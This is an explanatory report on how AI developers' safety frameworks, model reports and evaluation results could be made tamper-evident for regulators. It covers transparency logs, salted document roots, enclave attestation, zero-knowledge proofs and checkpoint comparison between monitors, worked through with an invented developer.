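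Every check made inside one branch succeeds. The AI Office hashes its file, finds that it matches entry 5, combines L5 with L6, D and E, and gets R. A researcher who downloads the framework from the website combines L5\* with the same three hashes and gets R\*. Their inclusion proofs are identical because the two logs differ only in entry 5. Readers who kept the four-entry checkpoint receive F or F\* as a consistency proof, and it leads to the root they were shown. A monitor that downloads all eight entries also rebuilds the root it was shown.

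Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues point out in *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) that if clients talk only to the server, it can always keep a different log for each of them and run each one honestly. Anyone judging a security proof for a log should check whether it covers this case. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes an earlier formal proof of Certificate Transparency that modelled the log as one trusted database shared by all parties. That assumption rules out split views, so the proof doesn't show that the log is protected against them.

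The operator cannot rejoin the branches. Two checkpoints of the same size are consistent only if they have the same root, and adding entries doesn't reconcile different roots. When the AI Office's log grows to nine entries, its new root combines R and L9. A researcher who holds R\* and receives L9 as a consistency proof will compute a different root. The operator therefore has to maintain both branches for as long as anyone checks them.

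The field for the replaced version also makes a split view harder to maintain. When Tarnfield issues framework 2.2, the entry must include the hash of 2.1, which is different for the two audiences. Tarnfield therefore needs two different entries even if it gives everyone the same 2.2. The fork still goes undetected until someone compares a checkpoint from each branch.

### Refuse any filing that is not in the log

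A developer who can skip the log has no need to fork it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an issuer can refuse to register its statements or register only some of them, so recipients should not accept a statement unless they can find a receipt from a log they trust. For safety documents, the AI Office or a state regulator would have to treat an unlogged document as not filed. When a document arrives, the regulator should:

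1. hash the file and compare the result with the entry;
2. check that the type, model, version and audience in the entry fit this filing;
3. verify the inclusion proof and the signature on the checkpoint;
4. verify a consistency proof from the checkpoint that it kept after the last filing;
5. keep the new checkpoint.

Browsers apply a weaker version of this rule. Under RFC 6962, they must reject a certificate without a log's signed promise to add it within a fixed time. They accept a promise because users cannot wait for the log to update before a web page loads. A log can fail to keep its promise, as Izenpe's did, so a regulator with days to process a filing should insist on the inclusion proof.

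A strict rule could make a developer miss a legal deadline if the log is down. Hof and Carle suggest submitting each item to several logs and requiring proofs from a quorum of them. A regulator could also accept a signed promise provisionally, as browsers do, and give the developer two days to supply the proof.

The rule is harder to apply to documents that the developer publishes but doesn't send to the state. California doesn't receive its own copy of a framework, so it has nothing to refuse, and the public can't refuse a web page. The state could instead say that a document doesn't count as published until it is in the log. California would probably need a new law for this, but New York's office might be able to do it by rule.

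### One slot for each version

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it belongs there. In *Gossip doesn't save Certificate Transparency*, Slepak (2014) objected that a rogue authority can log a fraudulent certificate openly, and users who compare checkpoints will find that they all match. Domain owners do search the logs for their own names, so Slepak was too pessimistic in concluding that this seemed to be "game over" for the scheme. But a dishonest AI developer could log a deceptive document openly in the same way.

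Tarnfield could log both texts as framework 2.1, with the 20% text in entry 5 and the 50% text in entry 9. It could then give the AI Office a proof for entry 5 and the public a proof for entry 9. Both proofs would be valid, and comparing checkpoints would not reveal the discrepancy because there is only one log.

To prevent this, the log needs a rule that each version of each document has one slot holding one text. The developer, document type, model and version number should identify the slot. The identifier should not include the audience, because Tarnfield could then file one text for the AI Office and another for the public and still say that it had followed the rule. A redacted copy needs its own slot, labelled as a redaction of version 2.1.

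The operator can enforce the rule by rejecting a second text. Similarly, Beshane's prototype, which records the decisions of software that filters requests to AI models, returns the original receipt if someone reuses a request's identifier with the same content and refuses the request if the content has changed. Outsiders can check for duplicates without trusting the operator, because a monitor can download a plain log of 1,000 entries and search it in seconds.

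Messaging services have the same problem on a much larger scale. If a service gives Alice a false encryption key for Bob, it can read her messages to him, so everyone needs to see the same key for Bob. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard last updated on 2 November, uses a second type of tree, called a prefix tree. Software turns the name of a slot into a string of bits, starts at the root, and goes left for each 0 and right for each 1 until it reaches a leaf. Each name leads to one leaf, which holds one commitment, so the operator cannot prove two different values for the same name under a single root hash.

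With a prefix tree, the operator can also prove that a name is missing by showing that its path ends at a gap or at a leaf with another name. A regulator could use this to confirm that it has the latest version of a framework. McMillion and Linker number versions from 0 and test a few of them. If the latest is version 6, the operator proves that versions 0, 1 and 3 exist, that 7 does not, and that 5 and 6 do. The method works only with consecutive whole numbers, so Tarnfield would have to list frameworks 1.0, 2.0 and 2.1 as versions 0, 1 and 2.

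But nobody can prove efficiently that a new prefix tree keeps every value from the old one. The operator could put the 20% text in the slot on Monday and replace it with the 50% text on Tuesday. McMillion and Linker therefore store every new root of the prefix tree, with the time, in an ordinary append-only log. The survey *SoK* (2023) calls this combination a verifiable log-backed map. The log shows that the map changed on Tuesday, but someone has to look up the slot under both roots to learn what changed.

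In key transparency, that person is the key's owner, who knows what the key should be. Tarnfield owns its framework's slot, but it is the company under suspicion, so a regulator or an outside monitor has to check the slot instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a registry, Mog, in which clients can audit their own part of the data with far less work than auditing all of it. That would suit a regulator that cares only about its own filings.

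For a few thousand documents, I would use a plain log and let each monitor build the map from its entries. A plain log is simpler, and anyone who reads all of it will see every duplicate. A log-backed map makes more sense if the log grows very large, or if most people are allowed to look up a document but not to read the whole log.

Neither design prevents a hidden version, such as a weak 2.1 that a strict 2.2 replaces within hours, because the two versions occupy separate slots. Hof and Carle propose a minimum time between versions, or an automatic alert when two appear close together. An alert seems better for safety documents, since a company that finds a dangerous mistake in its framework should be able to correct it the same day.

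### Who should run the log

The cheapest option is for each developer to run its own log. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* allows for this, with a signed log inside an organisation and, where appropriate, periodic anchoring to an outside service. Anchoring means posting the log's current root hash somewhere the organisation does not control. Without anchoring, the developer holds all the evidence. Zhang's software runs on the user's own computer, and the paper concedes that someone with full control of the machine can stop the program, change the stored records and rebuild the tree. A developer that runs its own log is still bound by every checkpoint it has handed out, but it can fork the log without anyone's help.

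The AI Office could run the log instead, since it already receives the full frameworks and model reports. Tarnfield would then need an accomplice in the office to create a fork. But if Tarnfield's report warned of a danger and the office did nothing, an official might want to delete the entry or give it a later date. Also, if Brussels and New York each ran a log, Tarnfield could enter a different framework 2.1 in each, and both logs would pass every check.

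A third party, such as a university, a non-profit or one of the companies that already run certificate logs, has less reason to cheat for either side, and it needs only the hashes, not the texts. The weak point is funding, because the log has to outlast the five years for which the state laws require developers to keep unredacted information. An operator that depends on the developers' fees has the same conflict of interest as an auditor they pay.

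I would choose a third party, have the regulators keep their own checkpoints, and require every document to be in two logs with different operators. The standard by Birkholz and colleagues already supports this, since a developer can register the same signed statement with several services and attach all the receipts to it. Both operators would then have to cooperate to create a fork.

### What exists in 2026

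That standard is the closest thing to a ready-made design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it in June as SCITT. The IETF wrote it for software supply chains, but the log could also hold a safety framework because the operator doesn't need to understand what it logs. Tarnfield would be the "issuer" and the framework the "subject". The log would return a receipt containing an inclusion proof, which a regulator can check without contacting the operator.

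The one-slot rule would have to be added, because by default an issuer can make several statements about the same subject, and a later one may supersede an earlier one. Operators set their own admission rules, which can depend on what is already in the log, so an operator could reject a second text for framework 2.1. The operator must also enter its admission rules in the log, so it could not quietly drop the restriction.

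Sigstore, a project that provides tools for signing software, runs a working public log. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, the new version of the log accepts file hashes and signed statements about files, and returns an inclusion proof within a few seconds. Organisations can also run their own copy. Sigstore has since decided to keep the older version as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, partly because the new one would require changes to users' software.

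Tarnfield could log the hash of its framework there today, but the service is a poor fit for two reasons. First, Sigstore's new log doesn't store the signed statements, so the seven fields would have to be kept and published elsewhere. A monitor who sees only a hash can't tell that it belongs to a second "framework 2.1". Second, Sigstore plans to replace its logs periodically and shut down old ones, and it tells users to keep the proofs themselves, so Tarnfield would have to store each proof and checkpoint with the document for at least five years.

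Some AI companies already use this service for software. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* explains that its AICR project enters signatures in the new log by default, so that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. Safety documents have received less attention. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)*, the working group's document list, had 39 related proposals in late November. More than a dozen concern records of what AI agents did or had permission to do, and one covers evaluation criteria fixed before a test. No title mentions safety frameworks, model reports or safety cases. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) proposes machine-readable system cards that track hazards and their fixes across versions. These cards are not a log, but they would be easier to hash consistently than PDFs.

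The published standards and research provide the parts for such a log, but no example of a lab or regulator that logs its safety documents this way. This is weak evidence that nobody does, since a company could enter hashes in a public log without announcing what they represent. Anthropic keeps a similar list of hashes, but it covers software flaws rather than safety documents, and Anthropic controls it. Neither the EU code nor the three state laws require a log entry, so for now logging would be voluntary.

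## Tie the public version to the full version

A log can hold the hashes of a full report and its redacted copy, but the two hashes don't show whether one text is a cut-down version of the other. The public therefore can't tell whether the visible text matches the regulator's copy. A developer can solve this by hashing the report in parts.

### One root for both versions

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer, files its full five-part Heron model report with the AI Office and publishes a version with two parts redacted. Publishing the redacted version is more than the EU code requires.

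| Part | Content | Public receives | AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended uses | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| 2 | Tests and thresholds | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| 3 | Prompts that defeated the safeguards | Hash only | Text and salt |
| 4 | Safeguards | Text and salt | Text and salt |
| 5 | Whether Heron reached the threshold | Hash only | Text and salt |

Before release, Tarnfield draws a random 16-byte salt for each part and computes five hashes, H1 to H5. For part 3:

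H3 = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ salt 3 ‖ part 3)

It then hashes the five results together to get one value for the whole report, the document root:

Document root = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ H1 ‖ H2 ‖ H3 ‖ H4 ‖ H5)

The salts must all have the same length. Otherwise Tarnfield could claim that the first sentence of a part is the end of its salt.

Tarnfield enters the document root in the log, in the slot for the full report and in the slot for the redacted copy. A member of the public then does the following:

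1. compute H1, H2 and H4 from the published texts and salts;
2. take H3 and H5 from the redacted copy;
3. hash all five together and compare the result with the log entry.

The AI Office computes all five hashes itself and should get the same root. If part 2 has a threshold of 20% in the office's copy and 50% in the public copy, the two copies give different values for H2, and at least one will not match the log.

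The parts can be as small as a paragraph, which lets Tarnfield withhold one paragraph instead of a whole chapter. A 200-page report with 2,000 paragraphs needs 2,000 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 64 kilobytes in total. Tarnfield has to decide how to divide the report before release, because splitting a part later would change the root.

### Why every part needs its own salt

Part 5 reads either "Threshold reached: yes" or "Threshold reached: no", so an outsider could find the answer behind an unsalted H5 in two guesses. A percentage would be hardly any safer, since a laptop can try all 1,001 values from 0.0 to 100.0 in under a second. With the salt, the outsider also has to guess a random value with 2^128 possibilities.

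Tarnfield needs a separate salt for each part of the report. It has to release the salts for parts 1, 2 and 4 so that the public can check those parts, and if part 5 used the same salt, anyone could use it to guess part 5. Tarnfield also needs new salts for each version. If part 5 kept its salt from version 1.0 to version 1.1, outsiders could see from a change in H5 that the answer had changed.

### Redactable signatures and selective disclosure

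If Tarnfield signs the document root instead of the file, its signature stays valid when someone replaces a part with its hash. Cryptographers call this a redactable signature. Years later, the AI Office could also release part 3 by publishing its text and salt, and anyone could confirm that Tarnfield had signed those words.

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) is an IETF standard that already works in nearly the same way. It is designed mainly for digital credentials, and lets a person show one organisation their birthdate and another their address. The issuer signs a list of salted hashes, one for each field, and the holder hands over the text and salt of the fields they want to show. The format requires structured data, so Tarnfield would have to convert its report from PDF. *SPICE SD-CWT* (Prorock, Steele et al., 2025) is a draft binary version,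 which would suit a SCITT log better because both use the same signing format.

These formats were designed for trusted issuers, such as a passport office. Here the issuer is the company under suspicion, so a regulator should change some of the settings.

The hash function used for safety documents must be collision resistant, which means that nobody can find two texts with the same hash. SHA-256 meets this requirement. Fett and colleagues treat collision resistance as desirable but not essential, but without it a developer could find two versions of part 3 with the same hash and show a different one to each regulator.

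The standard also recommends adding decoy hashes, which have no text behind them, when the number of fields would reveal something. Tarnfield could abuse these by telling the AI Office that the hash of an embarrassing part was a decoy. The office should either ban decoys or make Tarnfield show the random data behind each one.

The format hides the names of withheld fields as well as their contents. Under SB 53, a developer must describe what it redacted, so that description should go in a part everyone can read. The version number, date and model snapshot should also stay visible.

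The basic format does not prevent others from changing which fields are visible. A website that reposts the Heron report could remove part 4, leave H4 in its place, and still have a copy that matches the root. The log entry for the redacted copy should therefore list the parts that Tarnfield released.

### What a matching root proves

If the public and the AI Office both compute the root in the same log entry, the hidden text existed when the operator logged the root, and the office holds that exact text. The public can't confirm on its own that the office has the text, because it sees only two 32-byte strings for parts 3 and 5. The office could confirm this by publishing a one-line notice that it holds all five parts under that root, which would reveal nothing confidential.

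A matching root does not show that the report is true or that Tarnfield had a good reason for a redaction. If Heron reached the threshold but the answer in part 5 is "no", every hash still matches. Part 5 contains no dangerous detail and looks hard to defend as a trade secret, but the calculation works the same way whether or not a redaction is justified.

Hidden text can also change the meaning of visible text. Suppose part 2 gives a threshold of 50%, and a hidden sentence in part 3 says "In this report, the threshold in part 2 means 20%." Both audiences have the same document and the same root, but Tarnfield has told them different things. Only someone who reads all five parts can notice this. Regulators should forbid hidden passages that qualify visible ones, and auditors should look for them.

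Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of the company's safety goals, could use a document root. The public version has redactions, and the full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic published a root, any employee could check that the public goals match the internal ones without revealing the redacted text. Anthropic would need a new root for each revision, and the roadmap's page lists twelve updates between April and October 2026.

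### Keeping the full text for five years

California requires developers to keep redacted information for five years but does not require them to publish a hash of it. Suppose that in January 2027 Tarnfield redacts a paragraph of its framework that allows executives to waive the threshold. After an accident in 2030, someone at the company deletes the waiver from the retained copy. If the Attorney General then obtains that copy, it will look like an original. With a document root from 2027, the Attorney General could recompute the hash and see that the text had changed.

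The root would not show what the paragraph used to say or stop Tarnfield from destroying the copy. If Tarnfield loses a 16-byte salt, nobody can verify an honest copy, and the Attorney General can't distinguish the loss from tampering. A retention rule should therefore cover the exact file and its salts, and treat a copy that no longer matches the root as a failure to keep the record.

A root might be even more useful for records that a regulator doesn't see at first. Under Measure 10.1 of the EU AI Office's code, signatories keep detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and hand them over on request. The office might first ask for them years after release. A separate measure on model documentation requires protection from "unintended alterations" but doesn't mention deliberate ones.

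### Why a summary has no such link

The summaries that Measure 10.2 allows are new text, so a reader has nothing to combine into the document root.

Suppose the full report states that Heron completed 14% of the pathogen test at first and 31% after the testers improved their prompts. The summary reads "Heron scored 14% in standard testing." Tarnfield can log hashes of both documents to show that they existed by a certain date. But the hashes would be equally valid if the summary were fair, so they don't show that it left out the 31% result.

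Tarnfield could improve on this by including the public summary as one part of the full report. The AI Office would then see exactly what the public sees, next to the evidence, and Tarnfield couldn't give the office a franker summary under the same root. Each sentence of the summary could also cite the part of the report it condenses, so an official knows where to look. Someone would still have to decide whether "standard testing" is a fair description.

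An auditor who has read both the public summary and the full report can sign a statement about how they compare. The statement should include the hash of the summary, the document root of the full report, and answers to specific questions, such as whether the summary omits any result above a threshold. A general assurance that the summary is "fair" would give later readers little to check. The two hashes prevent the auditor from later claiming to have read a different version.

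This needs no new technology, and the auditors who start work in Illinois in 2028 could do it, but it relies on the auditor's competence and independence. Anthropic plans to publish a policy proposal by 15 December on evaluators who work inside AI companies, covering their funding, their access and how to protect their independence.

### Test results recorded in attested hardware

For a number such as Heron's 14%, the developer can offer evidence from the computer that ran the test. This requires a secure enclave, a protected area of the computer that runs programs in encrypted memory so that the machine's owner can't read or change them. The computer's chip holds a secret key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of the software in the enclave, which produces a signed statement called an attestation.

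Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used enclaves to design a test that neither the developer nor the auditor can falsify alone:

1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs the key together with the hash of the image.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
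3. The enclave runs the test and computes a single result.
4. The chip signs the result together with the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave posts this attestation to a transparency log.

With such an entry, the public could check that the 14% came from a particular model and test, without seeing the model's weights or the test questions.

Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on Amazon enclaves without graphics processors. This cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, while the uncompressed model scored 58.9%. An attested score for a compressed copy can therefore differ considerably from the score of the model customers use.

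Newer hardware removes most of the computing overhead. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave with an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor and reported an overhead below 5%. The questions came from a reserve set that no model had processed. Staff at AVERI, an AI verification institute, decrypted and judged the answers. The main obstacles were legal agreements and code review.

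The pilot did not rule out influence by Google. The evaluators could not inspect all the code, because replacing Google's proprietary components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Enclaves are supposed to protect users as long as the cloud operator and the chip maker don't collude, but here the cloud operator also owned the model under test. Trask and colleagues disclose these gaps and plan to revisit them.

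Even a perfect attestation covers only one run. Tarnfield could test Heron twenty times and publish the best score with a valid signature. Trask and colleagues cite a lab that tried 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. To prevent this, every run needs a log entry before it starts, so that outsiders can see which runs have no published result.

### Which model the results describe

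An attested result applies to one set of weights, but the service that Tarnfield sells as "Heron" might run another. A proposal from August 2026 addresses this in three steps:

1. The lab publishes a hash of each deployed snapshot as part of the model's name, and outsiders can replay its outputs.
2. The lab runs the tests for its system card in an enclave, which records full transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
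3. The lab places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits in advance to a condition for its release, such as public models overtaking it on every tracked risk.

The first step is partly feasible today. Any lab can hash its weights, but showing that a service uses those weights is harder. On 19 October, Anthropic reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began to sign all its internal token traffic, which exposed one rare and harmless glitch. Outsiders can't yet repeat this internal check.

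Replaying outputs is difficult because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Even adding the same numbers in a different order on a graphics processor can change the result, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May workshop held by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The summary still describes proving which model version is running as achievable with current methods, and it mentions a prototype that avoids the replay problem.

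A hash of the weights also leaves out the system prompt, the filters and anything else that changes the answers while the model runs. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that a company could make such changes for one political party or one person, and that hardly anyone else could find out. The hash should therefore cover the whole configuration. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that partly does this. Its public policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the runtime software and the system prompt.

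The second step worked for small models in the pilots, but it does not yet work for the largest. The weights of the most powerful models take up several terabytes, and the workshop summary describes current enclaves as generally impractical at that size. Enclaves also offer limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chips, which is a problem when the developer owns the data centre. Anthropic has published research on running models in enclaves, but called it an early sketch and said it was too soon to forecast specific designs.

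The third step is only an idea so far. The proposal does not name an escrow agent, and whoever took the job would hold a copy that spies and criminals would want to steal. Someone independent would also have to decide when public models had overtaken the old one, because the lab could put the decision off forever.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of particular results

The August proposal suggests zero-knowledge proofs for the period before the model leaves escrow. With such a proof, a reader can verify that a statement about secret data is true without seeing the data. The proof can be about the document or the model.

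A proof about the document is the easier kind. If part 5 contained a score instead of a yes or no, Tarnfield could prove that the score behind H5 is below 20 without revealing the score. The calculation being proved is tiny compared with running a model. The public would learn that the report gives a score under the threshold, but not whether the report is right.

A proof about the model removes that doubt for one test. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the auditor first chooses how to score the model. The developer then commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to them. The developer runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the claimed score. The developer sees the test texts, which could stay secret in an enclave, so the auditor needs new ones each time.

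Liang and colleagues estimate that proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters and a text of 512 tokens, and that checking takes under half a second. They added up benchmarks of separate operations on synthetic data rather than proving a complete run. Committing to the weights takes about two extra minutes per billion parameters, but only once per model. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would need about a day and a half. The proof applies to a copy of the model with rounded weights, and many tests of dangerous abilities involve far more than 512 tokens. Liang and colleagues warn against treating a certificate as a broader guarantee of safety.

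Other groups are working on larger models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, whose outputs anyone can verify while the parameters stay confidential. In August 2026 the startup Attestable announced results for a 31-billion-parameter model, at 53 tokens per second on a single H100. The IT company noze reviewed the announcement in *Cryptographic proofs over inference* and noted that Attestable had not published the proof system, the proving time or anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmark. A regulator would need all three before accepting such a proof in place of an auditor.

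## Compare checkpoints between monitors

In the forked log, the AI Office and a researcher each hold a signed checkpoint for eight entries, but the AI Office's has the root hash R and the researcher's has R\*. Neither can detect the fork alone. If one reads the root hash to the other over the phone, both learn of the fork within a minute.

### The procedure for two monitors

Two monitors that follow the same log should take these steps at each comparison:

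1. Exchange their latest checkpoints over a channel that neither the log's operator nor the developer controls.
2. Check that both checkpoints name the same log and carry its operator's valid signature.
3. If the sizes are equal, compare the root hashes. Equal roots mean that both monitors saw the same entries in the same order. Different roots prove a split view.
4. If the sizes differ, get a consistency proof from the smaller checkpoint to the larger one and verify it.
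5. Save both checkpoints and any proof.

The evidence from step 3 doesn't depend on either monitor's honesty, because neither can forge the operator's signature. The two checkpoints take up a few hundred bytes, and a court or a journalist can check them with the operator's public key. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues, 2015) adds a test based on time. A log can't shrink, so a checkpoint for nine entries signed at noon conflicts with one for eight entries signed three hours later.

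Step 4 can end without a clear answer. Suppose the AI Office's branch has grown to nine entries, while the researcher still has the checkpoint for eight. The operator can't produce a valid proof connecting the two, so it claims its server is down, ignores the request or sends the wrong hashes. This is suspicious, but an honest operator's server can also fail. Operators don't sign consistency proofs, so a researcher who shows a court a faulty one could have made it up.

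Chuat and colleagues use two kinds of alarm. An inconsistency message contains the conflicting signed checkpoints, and anyone who receives it can stop trusting the log immediately. A warning message reports a missing or faulty proof, and its recipients should first request the proof from the log themselves.

An operator who plans a fork can try to keep the two branches from ever being the same size. *Quantitative Verification of Certificate Transparency Gossip Protocols*, by Oxford, Parker and Ryan, models an attacker who gives the false branch more entries and a later timestamp than the real one. Both quick tests then pass, and only a missing consistency proof can alert the monitors.

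Monitors of a small log can avoid this problem by keeping every entry. The AI Office hashes the first eight of its nine entries and gets the root R, but the researcher's signed checkpoint for eight entries has R\*. The office can prove the split view with the two signed checkpoints and nine 32-byte leaf hashes, even though the operator refused to send a proof. Anyone can use those hashes to recompute the signed nine-entry root and check that the first eight entries give R, not the R\* that the operator also signed. A regulator can easily keep and hash a thousand safety documents, though a browser could hardly do the same for a certificate log with tens of millions of entries.

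### Designs for the web

Browsers can't contact each other directly, and the certificates they hold show which sites their users visit. Designers of gossip protocols for the web have therefore looked for an existing channel that could carry checkpoints without exposing anyone's browsing.

Chuat and colleagues use ordinary website visits to exchange checkpoints. The browser attaches its latest checkpoint to an encrypted request, and the website replies with one it got from other visitors. In one version, browsers and websites also pass on consistency proofs.

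A simulation of a year of this traffic in 112 countries used one day of real connections from a Swiss academic network and visit statistics for each country's 100 most popular sites. It assumed that one in a thousand internet users took part, about 2.5 million people, along with the 5.6% of sites that properly supported encryption. On average, about 70% of these users held a checkpoint less than a day old. When google.com was the only participating site, about 64% still did.

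Passing on the proofs cut the extra requests to the log caused by gossip from 8.6 for every 100 encrypted connections to about 6 for every 100,000.

The simulation measured how checkpoints spread, not how often users would catch a fork. Oxford and colleagues calculated the chance of detection in a small network of five browsers and five websites where the attacker deceives one browser. Under conditions chosen to be bad for detection, the chance that someone would notice the fork within 20 rounds was about 42%. Most participants in the model start with a checkpoint from before the fork, which is consistent with both branches. Detection improved considerably when the websites also exchanged checkpoints directly.

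The IETF worked on a standard as well. Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter (2018), in *Gossiping in CT*, describe three methods that are meant to work together:

- SCT Feedback: the browser saves the certificates and signed log promises that it receives from a website, and returns them on a later visit. If an attacker impersonated the site last week, the real site now gets the forged certificate and can pass it to an auditor. This tells the site nothing new about the visitor, but it only protects sites that install the software.
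- STH Pollination: websites act as pools where browsers and auditors leave checkpoints and pick up others. A minority of websites is enough. But browsers also have to fetch proofs, and these requests can reveal what their users visited.
- Trusted Auditor: the browser sends everything to an auditor that the user has chosen. The auditor sees the user's browsing history, so Nordberg and colleagues expected few people to use this method.

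Even a checkpoint can threaten privacy, because a log's operator could give one user a unique checkpoint and then recognise that user wherever the checkpoint appears. The draft therefore tells browsers to ignore checkpoints that are at least 14 days old and logs that issue more than one checkpoint an hour. This leaves at most 336 different checkpoints per log, which means that many users should share each one.

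Internet drafts expire after six months unless someone revises them, and the draft by Nordberg and colleagues was last revised in January 2018. The working group had submitted it for publication, but the IETF now lists it as "Expired (IESG: Dead)" without giving a reason. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that nobody deployed gossip protocols because the protocols required major changes to internet infrastructure, communication between many participants, or a blockchain. The first two obstacles apply to the Nordberg draft, which needed new software in browsers and on websites, and a private way to fetch proofs.

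Dahlberg and colleagues tried to spare browsers and websites most of this work. In their design, routers copy any checkpoint that passes through them unencrypted. A separate computer then requests a proof from the log that the copied checkpoint is consistent with the one the log gives to others. It connects through an anonymity network such as Tor, so the log's operator can't tell which router it works for, or which version to show it.

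To estimate how many users would be protected if networks copied the checkpoints passing through them, researchers traced connections for 20 days from about 3,500 networks on RIPE Atlas, a worldwide system of measurement devices. If the 32 largest networks copied checkpoints, they would cover 31.6% of the measured address space for connections to Google's server and 58.1% for connections to a log run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Google's share is lower because it has servers close to most users, so the connections pass through fewer networks. The design can't protect a user if the attacker controls their whole connection, and it stops working if checkpoints travel encrypted.

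### What browsers do in 2026

No major browser compares checkpoints with other users. Treitz and Robert Künnemann surveyed five browsers in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) and found that none checks for itself whether a certificate is in a log; the browsers accept the logs' signed promises instead. Dana Keeler of Mozilla said the same of Firefox in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025), and described a private way to audit the logs as future work.

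Chrome is the only browser in the survey known to audit some of these promises. Joe DeBlasio of Chrome's transparency team explained the process in 2023, in a mailing-list thread from 2022 titled *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* By default, Chrome picks a small share of connections and queries Google about the promise without revealing which certificate the user saw. If Google should have a record of the promise but doesn't, Chrome uploads the certificate and the site's name. Users who turn off Chrome's Safe Browsing don't take part.

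Google also runs a monitor called Monologue, which checks in near real time that logs are consistent and include the certificates they should (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). This would catch a log that shows Google two histories, but a careful attacker would show Google only one.

Treitz concludes that auditing a log's promises can remove the need to trust the log, while gossip can't. Comparing checkpoints doesn't catch a log that promises to add a certificate and never does, because the certificate is missing from everyone's copy. A regulator that requires an inclusion proof for every filing avoids this gap, but it still has to compare the checkpoint the proof leads to with the ones other monitors have seen.

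Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes a certificate format for Chrome in which a certificate authority signs the root of a tree, and each certificate is a short proof of inclusion in that tree. The first public certificates in this format are due in early 2027. An authority could still sign two trees, so someone has to make sure everyone sees the same one.

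### The odds with ten parties

AI regulators can compare checkpoints much more easily than browsers can, because they have no browsing history to protect, there are only a few of them, and they already know how to contact each other.

Suppose ten parties follow Tarnfield's log: a few regulators, an auditor, two government test institutes and some independent monitors. The operator shows nine of them the real log and shows the AI Office a false one. Ten parties form 45 pairs, and the AI Office belongs to nine of them. If two parties picked at random compare checkpoints, the probability that one has the real log and the other has the false one is 9/45, or 0.2.

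If each pair is picked independently, the chance that at least one of *m* comparisons exposes the fork is:

1 − 0.8^*m*

| Random comparisons | Chance of exposing the fork |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.99 |

A split view is hardest to detect when only one monitor sees the false log. If three of the ten see it, 21 of the 45 pairs include a monitor from each side, so one random comparison exposes the split with probability 0.47. A single isolated monitor also becomes harder to find as the number of monitors grows. With 100 monitors, a random comparison has only a 0.02 chance of including the isolated one, and it takes 228 comparisons to raise that chance to 99%.

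These figures assume that the AI Office is as likely to take part as anyone else. If it never compares checkpoints, the chance is zero, even if the other nine compare every day. The comparisons also have to include entries after the fork. In Tarnfield's log, the two versions split at entry 5, so a researcher whose last checkpoint covers four entries will find no mismatch with the AI Office's log.

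The parties are few enough to follow a fixed schedule instead of relying on chance. Each could call the next one on a list every week, with the last calling the first, for a total of ten calls a week. The AI Office would then compare checkpoints with two neighbours who both see the real log, so it is certain to find the fork if everyone is honest and up to date. If one neighbour works for the operator and lies, the comparison with the other still exposes the fork.

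Two dishonest neighbours could isolate the office, so parties worried about this should add links. In their design for certificate monitors, Kong and colleagues give the general rule that to tolerate *f* corrupt monitors, there should be at least 2*f* + 1 monitors, with enough links that removing any *f* leaves the rest connected. To tolerate two corrupt monitors out of ten, each party could call the next party on the list and the one directly opposite in the ring, which takes 15 calls.

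### The operator has to keep the two sides apart

The two branches can never rejoin, so the operator has to prevent every later comparison between the two sides. Researchers call this property fork consistency. It comes from SUNDR, a file system from the early 2000s for storing files on a server its users don't trust. The server could show Alice and Bob different versions of a shared folder, but after that it could never show either of them the other's later changes without revealing the fork.

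One successful deception therefore creates years of work for Tarnfield. The operator has to maintain both branches and hope that no checkpoint from one accidentally reaches someone who was shown the other. The AI Office might forward a framework to New York with its proof attached, or an official might change jobs and take over another regulator's files. Chuat and colleagues give a similar example of a country that deceives everyone behind its national firewall, where one person who travels abroad with a laptop could expose the fork.

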